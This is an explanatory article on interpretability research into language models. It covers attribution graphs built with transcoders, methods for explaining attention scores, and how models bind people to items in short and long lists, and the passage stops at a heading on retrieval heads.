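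$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term penalises differences from the real MLP output $y^{\ell}$. The second penalises active features, and the constants $\lambda$ and $c$ control how strict this penalty is. The research model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at a position and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active and an error of about 21.7%.

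Features that span layers make the graphs shorter. Models often amplify the same information over several layers, and ordinary transcoders need a new feature for each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features with ordinary transcoders, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The average path from prompt to answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, with ordinary transcoders, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features also reinforced each other over several layers. If the model itself works that way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it by hiding this interaction.

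Ameisen and colleagues first tested the transcoder by substituting it for every MLP at once and letting attention run as usual. This replacement model and the research model had the same most likely next token in 50% of cases. To exclude trivial tokens, they counted only those that the research model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not measure agreement on text in general. The test is also harsh, because errors from earlier layers distort the input to later ones.

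### A linear model of one prompt

An explanation of a particular answer can't rest on a model that might have given a different answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and its normalisation denominators (the numbers by which a transformer rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it).
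2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and position, add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as a constant error term.
4. Hold the attention patterns and denominators at their saved values.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because it includes error terms that make up the difference between them. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

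Step 4 is what makes the graph easy to compute. Once a head's attention weights are constants, the head just copies a fixed proportion of one position's vector to another, and a single number can express the direct effect of source feature $s$ on target feature $t$:

$$E_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{\text{enc},t}$$

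Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt. The "virtual weight" $w_{s\to t}$ measures how well the source's output matches what the target reads. The matrix $J$ adds up every route from the source's position to the target's, through the residual stream and through the OV circuits of the frozen heads, with each head's contribution scaled by its attention weight.

Suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has an activation of 3, one head attends to "Digital" with weight 0.8, and the copied vector matches the target with strength 0.5. The edge is then 3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.2. A target's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold. Some of these edges come from error terms, which have no incoming edges of their own, so researchers cannot trace a path back past them.

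### How the research model completes an acronym

The main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

About a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node over paths of any length is

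$$N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I$$

By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For a second acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", they show what different thresholds do:

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
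|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers completeness by 0.17.

The researchers then group features by hand. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so they merge the three into one "supernode". They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

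In the simplified graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activates features that promote its first letter in the right place. These features activate others for "DAG" as a whole, and both kinds raise the logit of "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym starting with N also contribute. "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

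To check the graph against the real model, the researchers reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode and observed the effect on the other supernodes. Suppressing the features for each word lowered the features for its initial, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected the group that promotes "DA". The single feature for A in second place had little effect on the answer at this strength, and a larger effect required an intervention five times as strong.

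These tests are less demanding than they look. A direct edge will almost certainly pass because the intervention uses the same fixed attention patterns as the graph, so only the indirect effects further downstream are informative. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers where suppressing it lowered the answer's logit most.

### How well the graphs match the model

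Several of the published scores come from very few prompts. For example, on one prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. This score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. The completeness scores on the same prompt were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Each step of the ordinary transcoders' graph was therefore about as well explained, but its longer paths reached error terms more often.

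In another test, on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicts. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fair guide to the relative influence of features on later ones.

The results were worse when researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the two models had moved in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalised error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded with each layer, and the size of the effects diverged more than their direction. The replacement model's predictions were therefore reasonably good a few layers ahead but much worse many layers ahead. Attention was frozen in both models, so changes in attention would add to these discrepancies.

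The method can fail on unusual text. When the prompt was a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels thoroughly only for addition, where they computed each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that several were wrong. One feature labelled "the sum ends in 5" in fact responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such mistakes are harder to catch in ordinary text, because nobody can list every possible input for a feature such as one that responds to legal obligations.

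Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The graph for one prompt may therefore contain a "say 'during'" feature while the graph for another contains a different feature with the same function, which makes it hard to combine graphs from several prompts into an account of a task.

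### What fixed attention leaves out

In one prompt, the narrator "always loved visiting Aunt Sally", and the next sentence, about what happened in sad moments, breaks off at "feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, which show that the model wrote "Sally" because the word occurred earlier. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to that word and not to "visiting" or "sad". An induction head would attend to it because "Aunt" came just before it, and researchers had shown this in two-layer models years earlier. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

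The researchers had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the tokens after the letter B in the question, but it doesn't show how the model singled out 1945. Searching by hand, the researchers found three features that are active on correct answers and showed that these matter, but they had to guess how the features direct attention.

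These failures arise because the main difficulty of each task is picking the right position. Length is not the cause, since both prompts are short. The acronym task involves little such choice, because every word contributes a letter. A long document contains many more candidates, so this kind of failure will probably be more common there. Suppose a user asks for the notice period in a forty-page contract and the model answers "thirty days". The graph might lead back to the words "thirty days" in one clause, which the user could have found with a text search. It would not explain why the model took the figure from that clause when six others also mention a number of days.

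Frozen attention limits the perturbation tests in the same way. If a researcher suppressed the features on that clause, the real model might attend to a second clause with the same wording and still answer correctly. With frozen patterns, the heads keep attending to the first clause, so the test makes that clause seem more necessary than it is.

### Explaining the attention scores

*Progress on Attention*, an interim report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, calls the question of why models attend where they do the core remaining problem. The researchers built multi-token transcoders, in which each feature moves information between positions using its own mix of the model's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that a behaviour is often spread across several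 heads, so studying any one head gives an incomplete view. But multi-token transcoders take the attention patterns from the model, so they can't explain why the model attends where it does. An early attempt to reconstruct the patterns from matched pairs of features gave mixed results. About a thousand induction-related features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others the researchers added.

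Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a more practical answer four months after the original method. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is attending (the query) and one from the position it might attend to (the key). If a sparse autoencoder rewrites both vectors as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

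$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i^{(q)}a_j^{(k)}\;u_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_j+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i^{(q)}$ is its activation at the query position. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and sort them by size. A large positive term means this pair of features drew the head's attention to that position.

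A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine, and the original graphs add all heads together. Separating them is difficult because information can pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a vector can cross each layer through any of them or stay in the residual stream. That makes 13 options per layer, 2,197 routes across three layers and about 138 billion across ten. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer and computing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in succession. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

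$$a_s\,a_t\left(u_t^{\top}W_O^{h}W_V^{h}\,u_s\right)A^{h}_{p_t\,p_s}$$

where $A^{h}_{p_t\,p_s}$ is the attention that the head pays from the target's position to the source's. In exchange, they give up transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new method fills in both steps of the induction. Heads at "Sally" attend to the title before the name and copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads then attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from only the attention computation, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

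They had to make this change in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads began to attend to "Sally" when the altered ones stopped, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. When the attention patterns of all other heads were frozen, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. Tests with frozen attention can therefore overstate how much the model depends on a few heads.

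For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues confirmed that "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, 1945, cause the relevant attention heads to attend to it. The effect is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They changed the model's choice by suppressing these features on B and adding them to A or C. It is only partly clear why the features are active on 1945. They seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error terms hide the connections back to the question.

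The method also revealed how Haiku answers a yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found that similar features on "banana" fed into the answer in both cases, but different heads carried them. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it does not. Changing the colour features that these heads receive was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. The old graphs could not show this mechanism, because they add up all heads and hold their attention patterns constant, while the answer here depends on which heads attend to "banana".

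QK attributions still explain attention scores, not the attention pattern that the softmax produces from them. The softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores at all the others, so a head may attend strongly to one word only because every other word scored low. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which of the other positions mattered. They also leave information about position for later work. If a text mentioned several aunts, for example, the model would presumably need some way to find the one mentioned most recently.

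Another obstacle is the number of terms, which Ameisen and colleagues had already described as a "quadratic explosion". If 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A prompt of 15 tokens has 120 pairs of positions and thus 1.2 million terms per head, while one of 3,000 tokens has 4.5 million pairs and 45 billion terms. In practice, a researcher can limit the analysis to the heads and positions behind an important edge, but the result then depends on having found the important edges first.

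### One head across many texts

An attention head that selects answers in a quiz may do something quite different in a novel. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for studying this. The tool displays a head's attention on many texts and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens, along with matching attributions for what the head copies. The paper describes four heads in Haiku 3.5.

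In the clearest QK attribution example, an induction head matches on more than identical words. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The attributions pair a feature for "ea" sounds at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

A second head, known for measuring the width of lines of text, also does two unrelated things. It connects the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Attributions on individual years suggested that it does the latter for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested the years one by one, they found that the head attends strongly only up to 1986.

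Luger and colleagues also returned to the head behind the multiple-choice answers and found that none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant, in quizzes, dialogue and code that classifies sentiment. They think this may be one general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test across many texts.

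The fourth head attends to items that don't belong. In 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", where one city was foreign, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". The attributions showed a feature for Zambia at that "a". An earlier head had put it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity earlier in the passage. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

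This last example shows how attention patterns in long documents can be misread. By the middle layers, a position may hold information from elsewhere in the text that is unrelated to the word there. Judging an attention pattern by the words alone can therefore make a meaningful pattern look random or suggest the wrong cause for it.

The tool examines one pair of tokens at a time, as do the QK attributions it relies on. Luger and colleagues note that they would therefore miss any rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". They also lack a version of the transcoder for attention, which would split each layer's heads into simple parts and reproduce the layer's output from them.

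### From tens of words to thousands

The graphs grow quickly with prompt length. At 100 active features per position, a prompt of 30 tokens has 3,000 feature nodes, with roughly 2 million possible edges between them. A document of 3,000 tokens has 300,000 nodes and roughly 20 billion possible edges. Storing its full table of connections at four bytes per entry would take 360 gigabytes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. They warn that long inputs slow it down and make this table prohibitively large, and the tool lets users limit the number of nodes to trace.

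Ameisen and colleagues have a similar option for longer prompts. They start at the output, trace back from the most influential nodes found so far, and stop at a set number of nodes. This avoids building the whole graph, but it measures influence with attention held fixed. A section heading that directs attention heads to the right clause but contributes no words to the answer would therefore get a low score and might be left out of the graph. "National" may be an example in the acronym prompt.

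People then have to interpret the graph. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) reports that this takes a few hours per circuit, "even on prompts with only tens of words", and that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation on such prompts. According to Anthropic, analysing the thousands of words in a modern model's written reasoning would require better methods and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the graphs. In November 2025, Hanna and Piotrowski's team still described labelling and grouping features as highly manual.

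The case studies in Luger and colleagues' 2026 work on attention heads explain individual attention links and do not trace a complete answer through a long text. Luger and colleagues list long contexts among the topics they would like others to study with their tool, and add that researchers have done less work on heads that often attend over long distances. One of their examples is how the instructions at the start of a conversation continue to guide a model through a long exchange.

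## Matching people to things in short and long lists

To answer the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to keep track of which person goes with which food, which researchers call binding. The model can't have learned in training that this Ann loves pie, so the answer must come from the vectors it computes while processing the prompt. Researchers first explained binding by studying lists of two or three pairs. They later tested the same explanation on lists of up to twenty groups and on prompts padded with 10,000 tokens of filler, so binding is one of the few cases where a short-prompt explanation has been tested directly on longer prompts.

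### Retrieval by place in the list

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked mostly with a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. One of their prompts places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asks for Bob's city. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with a shared tag, which they call a binding ID, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's. The tag is a vector that the model adds to whatever else it represents about the word:

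$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is the person, $a$ is the country, and $k$ is the number of the pair in the list. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular names and countries cancel out. They then added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now named Bob's city for Alice and Alice's city for Bob. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size instead had no effect.

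The tags depend on each pair's place in the list, such as "second", and hardly at all on token positions, so they stay much the same however many tokens separate the pairs. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information so that the two names gradually moved past each other, the answers barely changed. They also found that the model confuses tags that lie close together in the vector space, and its accuracy then drops to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. This causes little trouble in a list of two, but longer lists need more tags, some of which may lie too close together.

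Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, traced the tags to a small subspace that mainly encodes order. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a particularly clear demonstration. In its stories, one character fills a container with, say, beer, and another then fills a second container with coffee. Asked about the second character, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answers "coffee". A matching story reverses the order and uses new drinks, so the correct answer, "tea", comes first. When the researchers copied the vector at the last position from the matching story into the original run, anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both stories, so the copied vector must have carried "the first one"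 and not a particular drink. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word.

Those stories have only two characters. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), tested whether Llama-7B could name the object in a given box when there were seven boxes with one object in each. The model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. A circuit of 72 attention heads matched that accuracy on its own, and patching showed that most of the heads in two of its four groups carried the object's place in the list. But later researchers pointed out that place in the list predicted the model's answers much less well with seven items than with two or three.

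### Three ways to find the same answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, took up that discrepancy. They define three mechanisms, each of which passes different information to the last position:

- The **positional mechanism** passes on the place of the group that the question refers to. For "What does Tim love?", this might be "fourth group", and the model takes the food from that group.
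- The **lexical mechanism** passes on the word in the question, here "Tim", and the model looks for the food that goes with it.
- The **reflexive mechanism** passes on a pointer to the answer itself. The pointer identifies "tea" as the word to look for in the prompt, but it is not yet the retrieved answer.

The reflexive mechanism is needed because these models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, so a head can retrieve Tim's food from there, but the vector at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, which comes later. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" in the list, from there to "tea" in the question, and then to the last position.

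In ordinary prompts, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so researchers cannot tell from the answer which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts to tell them apart. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second prompt rearranges the same words: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Its correct answer is "pie". The researchers patch the vector at the last position of the second prompt into the first prompt. They do this at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, so the model still has to look up its answer in the original list.

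| If the copied vector carries | The model finds in the original list | And answers |
|---|---|---|
| the place of Ann's group (positional) | the second group, "Joe loves jam" | jam |
| the name "Ann" (lexical) | Ann's group, "Ann loves ale" | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | the word "pie" | pie |
| nothing that affects retrieval | Tim's group, as before | tea |

A single patch thus yields a different word for each mechanism. But "pie" is ambiguous, because the model would also answer "pie" if the patch had copied over a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. After the same patch, the model did not answer "cod", so the vector had carried a pointer to a word that the model could not find. One layer later, the same patch did produce "cod", so the model was not simply avoiding words missing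 from the prompt.

They also blocked attention to test how information reaches the question word. For questions whose answer comes first in its group, they stopped the question word from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6%. For questions whose answer comes later in the group, they stopped the question word from attending to any item in the list at all layers, and accuracy stayed at 90%. These results fit the definitions, because the lexical mechanism needs only the word in the question, while the reflexive pointer has to come from the list.

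### What happens in a list of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks using lists of 3 to 20 groups, such as boxes and their contents, musicians and their instruments, or chemicals and their containers. They tested two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two. Most groups have three members, such as a musician, a style and an instrument, so the researchers could also vary whether the answer came first, second or third in its group.

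With twenty groups, the positional mechanism almost fully determined the answer when the copied vector pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Many of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. The model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and on the lexical mechanism when it came last. Some answers matched none of the three predictions, but these clustered around the group the positional mechanism pointed to. If the vector pointed to the ninth group, the model might answer from the eighth or tenth.

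This pattern appeared in all nine models, though in the Qwen family the positional mechanism was more effective in larger models. It also held when the researchers randomly chose one of twelve phrasings, such as "is stored in", "was left in" or "ended up in", for each group, so it does not depend on repeating the same clause twenty times.

The 20% figure comes from patched runs in which the researchers deliberately made the three mechanisms disagree, so it doesn't mean that the model gets middle items wrong 80% of the time. When they made the positional mechanism agree with either of the others, the model consistently chose the answer the two had in common. In normal use, then, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can compensate for imprecise positional information. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that these two mechanisms pointed to, the model relied on position alone, and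 its answers were scattered around the correct group.

### A formula for the mixture

To see whether the three mechanisms together explain the model's choices, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them in one formula, which gives a score $Y_i$ to the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

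The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. In the four-pair example they are 2, 1 and 3. The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of exactly one group, by an amount that depends on where the group stands in the list. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and it raises the scores of neighbouring groups too. Its width varies with the place in the list:

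$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2+\beta\,\frac{i_P}{n}+\gamma$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to data, and $n$ is the number of groups. The fitted $\sigma$ is small at the start of the list, grows towards the middle and shrinks again near the end. Because the area under a bell curve is always 1, a wider curve is also lower. For example, if $\sigma$ were 0.5, the curve would peak at about 0.80, and its value at each immediate neighbour would be 14% of that. If $\sigma$ were 3, the peak would be only 0.13, and the value at each immediate neighbour would be 95% of the peak. The positional term then favours a region of the list but barely distinguishes between the groups in it, so even a modest lexical or reflexive contribution can decide the answer.

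The researchers tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on lists of twenty musicians. For each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices, they ran 150 patches and averaged the model's resulting probability distributions over the twenty candidates. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and used the rest to select and test it. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score runs from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical ones.

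| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but place points to exactly one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Place alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
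| Place alone, pointing to exactly one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. The explanation from short lists, in which the model goes to exactly one place, averages 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 from equal guessing. Part of the reason is that it puts all its probability on one group, so it scores badly whenever the model's answers are spread out. Using place alone works much better when the probability is spread around that place in a bell curve. The earlier researchers were therefore right that the model uses order, but wrong to expect that it can always use order to pick out the exact group.

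The 0.95 is based on averages over 150 runs, so it shows that the formula captures the model's general tendencies, not that it predicts each answer. The formula also has no terms for interactions between the mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed, for example, that the lexical mechanism contributes less when it points to a group close to the one the reflexive mechanism points to.

### Finding the two signals inside attention heads

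These patches replace the whole vector at the last position, so they cannot show how a particular head uses its contents. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for signals of place and identity in the queries and keys of individual heads. Their method compares cases where a chosen property matches with cases where it doesn't, while keeping other properties the same:

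$$\Delta C=\mathbb E\left[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{match}\right]-\mathbb E\left[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the query at the last position and $k$ is the key at a box label in the list. To isolate identity, for example, Lee and colleagues took a prompt about which box the jam is in and replaced the jam with a pen in a copy. The correct label has the same place in both prompts, so the difference between the two averages should reflect only the object's identity. A standard matrix decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in the query and key spaces that carry the signal, and their number. In small heads that Lee and colleagues trained themselves, the method recovered the correct number of directions, provided the head had enough dimensions to keep the two properties separate.

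The researchers applied this method to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with lists of nine objects in nine boxes. In the heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, place usually took up two or three directions and identity nine or ten. They then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either place or identity moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect.

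The number of directions did not seem to grow with the number of objects. If every place has to fit into the same two or three directions, neighbouring places will lie closer together in a longer list. That would be consistent with both the widening bell curve and Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses nearby tags. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have more direct evidence of crowding. When they trained simple classifiers to read a group's place from the model's vectors, the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists.

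Because attention scores are linear in the query, Lee and colleagues can also divide each score into a part due to place, a part due to identity and a remainder. In their worked example, the head relied more on identity than on place, and a visible part of the scores remained unexplained. Unlike the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues, the method needs no trained autoencoder, and the size of $\Delta C$ depends only on the width of the head, not on the length of the prompt. However, researchers must know which property they are looking for and be able to construct matching and non-matching cases. This is easy for jam and boxes, but they might not know what to compare when a head attends to an unexpected word in a long report.

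### More items or more tokens

A list of twenty groups also has more tokens than a list of three, so the model might track position less well because of the added length. To separate the two effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler until they were as long as the list of twenty. The model handled each padded list much as it handled the unpadded list with the same number of groups, with only slight shifts. Within this range, the number of groups therefore matters more than the number of tokens. But the range is narrow, because twenty short clauses come to no more than a few hundred tokens.

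Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, also vary the two separately, but measure only the models' answers. Their prompts assign tasks to a number of entities, add a block of irrelevant tokens, and then ask for one entity's task. For each of 30 open models, they looked for the number of pairs at which recall fell below the midpoint between chance and its level for a single pair. In the older Pythia family, this number was 3 at 410 million parameters and 4 at 12 billion. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to the test's maximum of 24 at 3 billion, but was only 16 at 7 billion. Ravulapalli and Chadha associate the gap between families with how developers trained the models, although a finer measurement of models of up to 3 billion parameters showed a clear effect of size and no clear effect of training. This preprint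 comes from a small company, and its two measurements disagree about some models, but it is still a reason not to assume that a larger model can keep track of more pairs.

Larger models may also use mechanisms that no one has described yet. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that the models it examined represent the current entity and the previous one in largely separate directions, and make only limited use of the information about the previous entity. It suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the most capable models, may have overcome this limit.

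### Adding thousands of tokens of filler

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the longest inputs in a separate experiment on the boxes task. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences with nothing the model needed to track and inserted them between the groups, as in "Ann loves ale, this is a known fact, Joe loves jam". They added up to 500 tokens between consecutive groups, or about 10,000 in total. They published results of this test only for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

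The three mechanisms contributed in much the same proportions as before until filler had lengthened the prompt to about ten times its original number of tokens. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and more answers came from the group indicated by the positional mechanism or from a group near it. The positional information also became less precise, especially for early groups. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but it retained more for the second half.

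The basic account thus held as prompts grew from a few hundred tokens to a few thousand, but the balance between the mechanisms changed in the longest prompts. A group's place is also not fully independent of token positions. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two names past each other within a short prompt, the exact positions hardly mattered. Adding thousands of tokens did disturb how the model tracked each group's place, even though the order of the groups stayed the same. Some of this may be specific to Gemma 2, which Google designed for inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, because the longest prompts exceed that limit.

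Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that their result might explain "lost in the middle", the tendency of models to use information in the middle of a long input less well than information near its beginning or end. On their account, the lexical mechanism weakens, so the model increasingly has to rely on place just when place has become unreliable for most of the list. This is plausible but fits the effect only loosely, because in the longest prompts information about place was missing from nearly all of the first half, not mainly from the middle. The experiment also measured which mechanism prevailed when the researchers put them in conflict. Supporting the explanation would require showing that unpatched models fail on the same items for which these signals are weak, and ideally that strengthening the signals corrects the errors.

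The filler is also easier to ignore than the text of a real document. It contains no other people, boxes or foods, whereas a forty-page tenancy file might name the tenant a hundred times, also call her "she" or "the lessee", and mention a guarantor with the same surname. Each item in the experiments belongs to exactly one group and stays in it. In the file, the tenant might have one address on page 2 and another on page 30, so a mechanism that searches by her name would find several possible addresses. Place in the list is also harder to define, because the file has no fixed sequence of groups in which her address could be "the ninth". In 2024, Dai and colleagues had already called for an analysis of binding on real-world data.

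## Finding a fact in a long document

Before a model can decide which of the tenant's two addresses is current, it has to find them in forty pages. Researchers usually study this ability with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They insert one sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a question that only the needle answers. The test is artificial, but it suits interpretability research because the researcher knows exactly which tokens the model needs.

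### Retrieval heads

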